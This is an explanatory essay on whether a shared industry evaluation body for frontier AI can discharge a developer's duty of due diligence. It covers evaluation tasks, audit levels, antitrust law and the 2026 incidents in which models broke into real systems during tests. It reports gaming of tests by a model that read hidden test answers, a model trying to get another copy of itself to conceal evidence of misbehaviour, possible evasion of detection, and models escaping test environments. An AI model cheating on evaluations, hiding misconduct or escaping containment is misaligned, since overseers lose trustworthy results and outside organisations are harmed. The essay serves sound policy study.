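# Whether a shared industry evaluation body can discharge an AI developer's own duty of due diligence

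## What a shared evaluation body is, and what it means to discharge a duty

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and three of the largest now plan a common body that would do part of this testing or set the rules for it. Suppose a company sends this body a new model. The staff spend three weeks checking whether the model can break into computer networks or guide someone through making a biological weapon, and report that it stays below the agreed thresholds. The company releases the model. Four months later, a criminal group uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, harming patients, and the hospital asks why the company released a model that could do this. The company replies that it submitted the model, that the body cleared it, and that it owed nothing more.

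Whether that is a good reply depends on what the company owed, to whom, and how much of that duty an outside party could carry out on its behalf.

The company in this example is a developer, which means that it trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) and releases it or uses it internally. The three weeks of tests are a dangerous-capability evaluation, an assessment of whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm or cause it on its own. A shared evaluation body is an organisation that several developers fund or join, and that either tests their models or sets and supervises the tests. Due diligence is the investigation and care that a legal duty requires of someone before and while they act. For a developer, it plausibly includes finding out what a model can do, deciding whether its safeguards are good enough, and watching what happens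 after release. To delegate is to have another party perform a task that one's own duty requires, as the company did when it sent its model away for testing.

### Three meanings of "discharge"

When a developer claims to have discharged its duty, it may mean only that somebody has carried out the tests. It may mean that it has satisfied its legal duty, so that it is not in breach even if harm follows. Or it may mean that somebody else, such as an insurer, the evaluator or the injured person, bears the loss. People easily confuse these meanings because in ordinary cases they occur together.

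They can differ in ordinary cases too. Suppose a landlord must use reasonable care to keep a boiler safe. She hires a qualified engineer, who runs the standard checks and signs the form. But the tenants had told her twice that week that the flame burned yellow and that they had headaches, and she neither told the engineer nor switched the boiler off. If carbon monoxide then poisons the tenants, the signed form proves that the boiler was inspected, but not that the landlord took reasonable care given what she knew. The form also does not by itself shift the cost of the injuries from her to the engineer.

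Insurance would shift the landlord's loss without making her conduct any more careful. If she had passed on the complaints and followed the engineer's advice, she might have satisfied her duty, and the tenants might then have had to bear the loss. For some hazardous activities, the law avoids that outcome by making the operator pay no matter how careful it was.

The developer's reply to the hospital shows that somebody performed the tests. Whether the developer met its own duty also depends on facts that a clearance need not contain: whether it released the same version of the model that it submitted, whether its own staff had seen the model behave worse than it did in the body's tests, what safeguards it put in place, and how it responded to the first reports of misuse. A contract between the developer and the body could decide which of them ultimately pays, but it could not remove the claims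 of a hospital that never signed it.

### Who evaluates frontier models now

Several kinds of organisation already do some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. In Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described its role as coordinating best practices and sharing safety research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models for their governments. Non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, are independent of both governments and developers.

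Of these, only the Forum belongs to the companies whose models are at issue, and it does research and issues guidance. The planned body would also belong to such companies, but its work would be closer to that of the institutes.

### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The proposal behind the plan comes from an essay that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He called on the United States to establish a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which is a body that an industry runs or funds and that sets and enforces rules for its members. It is private and funded by the industry, but it polices American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

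In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body develop test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Industry would provide most of the money, because world-class staff and large-scale computing are expensive. A model would count as frontier-class if it passed thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields, along with signs of deception and attempts by the model to bypass its safeguards. The body would at first write these tests in consultation with developers, and later build its own held-out tests, which developers could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

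Developers would begin by sharing models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that shared its model three days before launch would still comply. Hassabis wrote that the protocol could become compulsory once it had been shown to work, and frontier models would then have to pass before deployment in the American market. A pass would satisfy the legal duty to pass, but Hassabis does not address whether it would also satisfy a duty of care towards people the model later harms. He would still encourage developers themselves to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong internal security, vet key personnel and pay for enough safety research. They would also work with the body on critical vulnerabilities that emerge after release.

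Accounts of the board differ. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026), which draws on an interview with Hassabis, describes a board with an independent majority of credentialed experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The essay describes only a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Independent members could outvote the companies that pay for the body if they held a majority, but might not be able to otherwise.

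The proposal appealed to developers partly because it offered predictability. In June the Commerce Department placed two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their launch, after Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but had to disable both models worldwide, and it complained that the negotiation over restoring them had followed no rules or protocol. Under Hassabis's scheme, as TechCentral pointed out, a published protocol would have governed the tests before release and a managed process would have handled flaws found afterwards, though the government would have kept its export-control powers. The episode also shows that an outside party can find a weakness in a safeguard after release, which a clearance given before launch could not have taken into account.

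Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all responded warmly to the essay. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, says that working groups from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting since July. It also reports Altman's argument that the leading developers must set up a standards body even without government backing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, an AFP story in The Straits Times.

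Citing unnamed sources, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were setting up the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. A Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

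SAFA's main tasks in this account would be to support third-party testing before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add further tests. Nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work.

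If SAFA tested models, a developer could say that SAFA had examined its particular model. If SAFA only wrote standards and accredited auditors, the developer could say that it had followed the standard, or that it had hired an auditor whom SAFA considered competent. SAFA might then never have examined the model itself, and the developer's due diligence would rest on work done by the developer or its chosen auditor.

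It is also unsettled who would join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under SAFA's standards later by reaching the relevant thresholds. The published accounts contain nothing definite about enforcement. Without a counterpart to the SEC, SAFA would be privately funded like FINRA but would lack a public supervisor. A legislature or regulator could give SAFA's findings legal weight, and a court might treat them as evidence of care. Until one of them did, a clearance would bind only those who had agreed to be bound by it.

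Press coverage up to 4 December 2026 contains no report that SAFA has launched, although the companies may have taken formal steps without announcing them widely. SAFA is separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force. The accord asks each company to engage its own external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. After a meeting on 3 December, the signatories committed to hiring those auditors by the end of the month and having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). SAFA might one day accredit such auditors,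 but the accord does not depend on it.

### Support and opposition

The case for a shared body rests on expertise, money and competition. Hassabis argues that testing must keep pace with the technology and that only substantial funding, mostly from industry, will attract the people who can do it. On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for common standards so that more cautious developers would not fall behind less cautious ones. They also wanted proof of adequate safeguards before a developer crossed the next threshold of capability. Their statement appears in a Hungarian summary of Axios's reporting, Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026).

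Amodei would prefer a government agency with statutory powers, although his own company is one of the three behind SAFA. In June he proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with authority to block unsafe models. The outline he published on 30 November, as Portfolio describes it, would require risk assessments even for models that a developer never releases, audits by the state or by licensed auditors, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Regulators could stop training or deployment above certain thresholds if safety guarantees were missing, even if no imminent danger had been identified. He thinks only legislation can secure general compliance, since a single company can undo a voluntary arrangement by breaking its word. Supporting SAFA while asking for a statute is consistent if SAFA is seen as a stopgap, but a clearance from SAFA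 would be very different from one issued by such an agency.

Some governments are moving toward statutory requirements. Recommendations released by California's governor on 18 November would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout development and deployment. The announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), criticises Washington for leaving AI companies "to police themselves". Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for a frontier AI regulator and require companies to allow independent evaluation, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft bill yet. Several American states already have narrower laws, which Tam summarises in *United States*.

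Other critics doubt that an industry body can restrain the companies that pay for it. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, pointed to international standard-setters in finance, which succeeded because ignoring them was costly. He argued, in remarks reported by TechCentral, that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". Bill Gates has likewise called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, a charge with antitrust implications. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, disputes who should draft them, who may take part and whose interests they serve. He has a commercial interest because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but the concern does not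 depend on his motives. A standard that only the largest developers can afford to meet would exclude competitors even if its drafters meant well.

Zuckerberg objects on different grounds. He rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But a developer can send its model to a common body and remain fully responsible for it, much as the landlord could hire an engineer and keep a landlord's duties.

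Hassabis seems to accept some version of this. He gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, and he is the most prominent technology figure behind the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III launched in London on 4 December. One of them is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant as a basis for regulation. They also do not define what is foreseeable, but a shared body's findings would bear directly on that. If the body reported that a model could help to attack a hospital's network, the developer could more easily foresee that harm and would find it harder to defend releasing the model.

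## Which evaluation tasks a shared body can take over

A shared body can do most of the testing of a model, and may do some of it better than any single developer could. But it needs help from its members (the developers that belong to it) at nearly every step, and the member that developed the model keeps control of it throughout. To find out whether a model could help to attack a hospital's network, for example, somebody has to think of that attack, build a test for it, get access to the model, push the model hard enough to show what it can do, and score the results. Somebody must then try to break the safeguards, compare the findings with a threshold, decide whether to release the model, and monitor how people use it.

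| Task | What the body needs from the member | What the body can produce | What only the member knows or controls | How the task goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Planned users, uses and tools | A common list of ways a model could cause severe harm | Product plans and internal uses | The list omits a use that only the member had in mind |
| Test design | Technical details of how the model runs | Private tests for all members' models | Whether the training data contained similar tasks | The model has practised on similar tasks, or the tests are too easy |
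| Access | The model, with and without safeguards | A record of which version it examined | Which other versions exist | The member releases a different version |
| Elicitation | The best prompts, tools and settings | An estimate of what a determined user could get from the model | Methods that its own engineers use | Weak effort makes a strong model look weak |
| Scoring | Full transcripts, including the model's reasoning | Scores under one rule for everyone | Similar behaviour in internal use | The result depends on a disputable rule |
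| Safeguard testing | The settings planned for release | A list of attacks that worked | Live settings and exceptions for particular customers | The member changes a filter after the test |
| Comparison with a threshold | The member's threshold, if there is no common one | A finding of "above" or "below" | How its own policy defines the threshold | The test and the threshold measure different things |
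| Release decision | Its release plan and remaining concerns | Advice or, by contract, a veto | Date, customers, tools and last-minute evidence | The member treats a pass as a reason to release |
| Monitoring after release | Incident reports and usage data | Warnings to all members, and new tests | Live traffic, user accounts and the power to withdraw the model | The body hears of misuse late or never |

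### Threat models, tests and access

Threat modelling means working out who might cause severe harm with a model, how, and what help they would need. Most large developers already do this for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of that December. The policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some addressed a model that copies itself from server to server, and Meta's was limited to cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

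A shared body could replace these lists with a common one and consult experts whom no single member employs. It would still depend on each member for facts about that member's product. A model that answers bank customers' questions and one that runs commands on a hospital's servers need different threat models, even if the underlying model is the same.

Test design is the easiest task to share. Members split the cost, none of them can pick a test that favors its own model, and the body can compare a new model's score with the scores of rival models. The main drawback is that a flaw in a shared test affects every member at once.

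The body needs access to the model to run the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for AI companies in which auditors can, at a minimum, send a model prompts through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Because safeguards can fail, auditors also need a version without them to estimate the worst case. OpenAI provided both kinds of access when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI also supplied the raw record of the model's reasoning and a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex software.

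A shared body may not know whether it is evaluating the right model. A developer may have dozens of versions, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product and variants tuned for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can correctly find the flagship product well controlled while missing a riskier version elsewhere in the company. The body can ask for a list of all versions, but it can't easily check that the list is complete.

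### Elicitation and scoring

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show its full ability. For example, a model might fail to break into a test network when the software around it stops after 50 steps, but succeed when allowed 500. An evaluator who tried only 50 steps would report that the model is weak. The developer's engineers usually know which settings, prompts and tools work best, and some of that knowledge is commercially valuable. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison commit the developer to full elicitation. If a member developer withholds its best methods from the shared body, the body will underestimate the model, and the developer will have good reason to know that the result is too low.

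On long tasks the scoring rule can decide the result, although scoring seems more mechanical. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

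METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave an estimate of 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

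If the agreed threshold had been 48 hours, the model would have been below it on METR's usual rule and above it on the other two, although its behaviour was the same. A shared body could choose the rule in advance and apply it to every member, which is better than letting a developer choose after seeing the scores. The body would still have to defend its choice. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure ordinary software work. But a model that gets at the files behind its own test has shown some skill at gaining unauthorised access, which evaluators worried about cyberattacks would not want to ignore.

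METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

### Safeguards and thresholds

To test safeguards, evaluators try to get forbidden help from the model, set up as the member plans to release it. They can report which attacks worked and how much effort each took, but only for the settings they tested. A member might later relax a filter for trusted customers or change the point at which its monitoring software alerts staff. Changing the software around the model changes the risk even though the model stays the same, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift".

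Comparing results with a threshold is simple only if the test measures what the threshold describes. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contained capability thresholds, which differed in important ways. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons was met if a model gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold was met if a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale, relative to a world without generative AI.

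Suppose the shared body runs a trial in which some students use the new model to plan an experiment and others use current search engines and an older chatbot. The students with the new model do slightly better. This result does not answer OpenAI's question, because the comparison group had better tools than anyone had in 2021. It does not answer Google DeepMind's either, because the comparison group used generative AI and nobody estimated the resulting harm.

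Common thresholds would fix this if members could agree on them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires each large developer to publish how it defines and assesses its own thresholds. A member could perhaps adopt the body's thresholds as its own, but would then have to explain why they suited its models.

### A model that changes during the 30 days

Suppose a member uses the full 30 days before release that Hassabis's proposal allows. It submits a chat model with the filters it plans to use. With the filters off, the model completes 2 of 20 simulated break-ins. With the filters on, it refuses 97 of 100 requests for help with cyberattacks. It also gives biology students no measurable help in planning dangerous experiments. After two weeks, the body reports that the model is below every agreed threshold.

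Ten days before release, the member fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at long programming jobs. On release day, the member also gives the model a web browser and a terminal where it can run commands.

The report is still accurate about the model that the body tested. Its findings are less reliable for the model that the public receives:

- The break-in result is the most doubtful. More training in programming could improve the model's hacking, and a terminal lets it try an attack, read the error message and try again.
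- The refusal rate is also doubtful. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to, and the browser exposes the model to instructions that attackers have planted on web pages.
- The biological result may survive the fine-tuning, which concerned code. The browser could still let the model find and combine papers that it could not recall before.

Changes such as extra programming practice and access to a terminal are more likely to invalidate a finding that a model is safe than a finding that it is dangerous. If the model had completed 15 of 20 break-ins in the first test, these changes would be unlikely to make it harmless.

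The member's training staff know about the fine-tuning as soon as they do it, and its product staff have probably planned the new tools for months. If the member reran the break-in tests, it may also know the new score. The body will learn about the tools by the time the member announces them, but it may never learn about the fine-tuning unless the member tells it or it checks that the released model matches the one it tested. A hospital that sees only the word "cleared" has no way to discover either change.

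Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. In this example, the report would cover one version of the model, with specified filters and without a browser or terminal. The clearance would lapse ten days before release, and the member would have to arrange a new test or knowingly release an uncleared model. This works only if the member reports the change or the body can detect it. The body could instead forbid changes after the test, but then the member could not repair the flaws the test revealed.

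### How evaluators describe the limits of their work

Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence each can justify. A level 1 audit covers a particular system, takes between a few weeks and a few months, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. It can find glaring failures in safeguards and dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, but not abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, systems the company has not disclosed, or deliberate concealment. The developer in the hospital example received something close to their sample conclusion for this level, which is that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

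Level 2 takes months at least. Auditors read internal safety documents, interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the company deploys the same model they examined. They can catch careless safety work or a company that reported only its favourable results, but they could still miss a hidden training run. At level 3, auditors stay for years and can examine any system or decision. Level 4 is meant to detect deception even by a determined, well-resourced company, partly through checks on the computing hardware.

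In January 2026 the same paper described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible. It recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

A body that first sees a model 30 days before release can therefore hardly offer more than level 1. It could offer more if its staff already worked inside the company. According to ETV Bharat, Amodei announced on 12 September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. This could remove the obstacle at one developer.

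METR was similarly cautious about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, warning readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

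METR also said that a better-behaved model might worry it more. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI's internal monitoring caught it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A later model that showed fewer problems might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In a January 2025 post, METR had argued more broadly that pre-deployment testing is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

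### When the evaluator does not run the test

Sometimes an evaluator has no time to test a model. METR has limited staff and could not promise every large developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. One suggestion from METR's side was that if it had a formal arrangement with a developer but lacked the capacity for some evaluations, the two would probably want to tell the public that the developer had done its part. The missing evaluations would be METR's fault and should not count against the developer.

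That is fair if the question is whether the developer cooperated. But the evaluator's staff shortage does not justify releasing the model as if the tests had taken place, because it gives the developer no reason to think the model is safe. If the landlord's engineer cancels, the landlord is not to blame, but she knows that nobody has checked the boiler. She can call another engineer or leave the boiler off. The developer can likewise run the tests itself, hire someone else, release the model to a few customers first, or wait.

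A general rule that missed tests never count against the developer would also create a bad incentive. Members could understaff the shared body, which they fund, or all submit their models in the same busy month, and still claim to have done their part. A missed test is easier to excuse if the developer gave plenty of notice and its own tests checked for the same things, so that the body's result would have been a second opinion. It is much harder to excuse if the developer withheld access that the body needed. METR saw developers' reluctance to share access and information as a bigger obstacle than its own lack of capacity.

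### Why the release decision stays with the member

A contract could forbid members to release any model that failed the body's tests. That would give the body a veto, but each member would still have to decide whether to release a model that passed and, if so, when, to whom, and with which tools and safeguards. These choices affect the risk. For example, giving a model to 50 vetted security companies may be reasonable even when offering it as a free download would be reckless.

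The member also has the latest evidence. If its engineers discover the night before launch that a simple trick disables the main safeguard, only the member can stop the launch in time. The body could try to solve this by stationing staff at the company with access to every internal test result and the power to block a release. But those staff would then be helping to run the release process, which would make it harder for the body to judge that process independently.

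Existing safety policies also leave this decision with each company. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. A company that joined a shared body would still have to apply its own conditions unless it changed its policy.

After release, the member is in an even stronger position because it can see how customers use the model, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. The shared body's one advantage is that it can collect reports from several developers and warn all of them about a new form of misuse, but it depends on members to send those reports. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator without that information would have had a less worrying picture of the model.

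### Joint testing and joint restraint under US antitrust law

American antitrust law would make it risky for members to make release decisions together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by considering whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps it. Joint testing is usually easy to defend, because members save money and learn about their products while remaining free to compete. An agreement not to release a model is much harder to defend, because it keeps a product off the market.

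A safety motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that pressure to cut prices would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the society could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

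Setting standards falls between joint testing and joint restraint. It can help buyers and improve safety, but the people who write a standard may work for companies that gain from excluding a rival. Hydrolevel, the plaintiff in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant competitor, who served on the society's boiler subcommittee, helped draft a query to the society, and the subcommittee's chairman prepared a reply that cast doubt on devices like Hydrolevel's. The competitor's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had never approved the scheme. A shared AI body would face a similar risk if an engineer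 from one member wrote an official interpretation that made a smaller rival's model look unsafe.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its safety code. Allied Tube, the largest of these makers, argued that it was only trying to influence government, since many states and cities adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court held that this did not give it antitrust immunity. The Court also recognised that private standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures keep interested members from biasing the result.

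The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives some antitrust protection to bodies with good procedures, including openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and a body that notifies the antitrust agencies in time is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The Act does not extend this protection to the companies that take part. It also might not cover SAFA if three companies wrote the standards without giving outsiders a proper role.

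In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to let developers discuss certain safety matters. The request met with suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said on 15 September that his "alarm bells go off" when companies seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination could protect established companies from challengers, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the industry's request as "a ruse".

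Other critics thought a waiver unnecessary. In The Indian Express story, several antitrust experts said that existing doctrines already permit coordination to prevent catastrophic risks, and pointed to an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver.

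*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, collects anonymous answers from a group of antitrust specialists. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One respondent thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety under existing law, but admitted that legal uncertainty might deter useful cooperation. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that antitrust agencies lack the remit and expertise to weigh safety against competition.

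Separating shared tests from a shared pause makes these views easier to reconcile. Existing law probably allows developers to exchange findings about a dangerous flaw and to write tests through a fair procedure. It is much less likely to allow them to agree that none will release a stronger model before a certain date. An agreement to withhold only models that fail a common safety test is harder to classify. Its chances of being found lawful would depend on how narrow the test was, who wrote it, and whether outsiders could challenge it.

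A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September could test part of this distinction. Four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, based largely on public statements their leaders made six days earlier. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, but do object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". It is safer for a shared body to give each member its results and let that member decide alone, without first finding out what the others will do. A member that decides this way will find it hard to claim later that the body made the decision.

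## Test breaches in 2026 at developers that used outside evaluators

In 2026, AI models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside evaluator, the Israeli company Irregular, had built the tests for all four developers. These competitors therefore relied on the same evaluator, as SAFA's members would if SAFA tested models itself.

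Irregular, founded in 2023, employs about 35 people, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Its tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Developers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards for such tests, so isolating the simulation is the main protection for everyone outside it. Irregular's tests lacked that isolation, and the models could reach the internet.

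The breaches were discovered after OpenAI disclosed a separate one on 21 July, in which its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident did not involve Irregular, but it led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's environment. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in the same kind of incident.

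| Developer | Date of the tests | How it found out | Public disclosure | Who told the victims | What it said about fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 (one incident); April onwards (three) | Its own searches, from 23 July | 30 July; 9 September for the January incident | Anthropic | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular |
| OpenAI | Not given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | Not specified | A misconfigured test environment |
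| Meta | Not given | From Irregular | 5 or 6 August | Not specified | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | May 2026 | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Google says it made sure they knew | Gemini had unintended internet access, but Google's safety checks worked |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own reports, while Meta and Google confirmed incidents that journalists were reporting. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a CNN story that includes Meta's statement. Meta promised a full report once it had the facts, according to Globes. Google confirmed its incident after a Wall Street Journal story, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

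### One fault, several clients

Irregular gave its own account on 14 August, in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had invented a company name for one exercise and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website with that name. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real website instead of the simulated one. Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight" and said it had enabled internet access unintentionally. Because it had given the same exercise to several clients, models from different developers attacked the same website.

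The error therefore spread as a flaw in a shared test would, except that it harmed outsiders instead of distorting a score. But sharing an evaluator also helped the warning spread, because Irregular could tell its other clients within days of Anthropic finding the problem. Anthropic could not easily have warned them itself without knowing who they were.

The extent of the fault is less clear. Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that later disclosures were not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic had reported that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. In September, Anthropic disclosed the January incident, which happened in a test that the same partner had built. The accounts are compatible if "issue" means the open internet connection, but then the fault affected more than one exercise and lasted for months.

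Irregular also said it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google did not comment for another five weeks. A week earlier, Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its August post did not give the total number of incidents, and clients could not have learned it from anything else Irregular published. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the post contained "a lot of marketing spin".

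### Who was watching the tests

Nobody has published the contracts, so it is unclear who had formally agreed to monitor the runs, but Anthropic's account shows that neither side monitored them well enough. Both could have verified the internet settings beforehand, watched the logs live and read the transcripts more thoroughly. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its own monitoring programme had missed third-party evaluations "above all". It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

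Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search contained a breach, so a small sample would probably have missed them all. A random sample of 1 run in 100 would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and Anthropic would have had to review almost a third of the runs for a 90% chance. The first search itself missed the batch of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic found that batch only in August, while collecting material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

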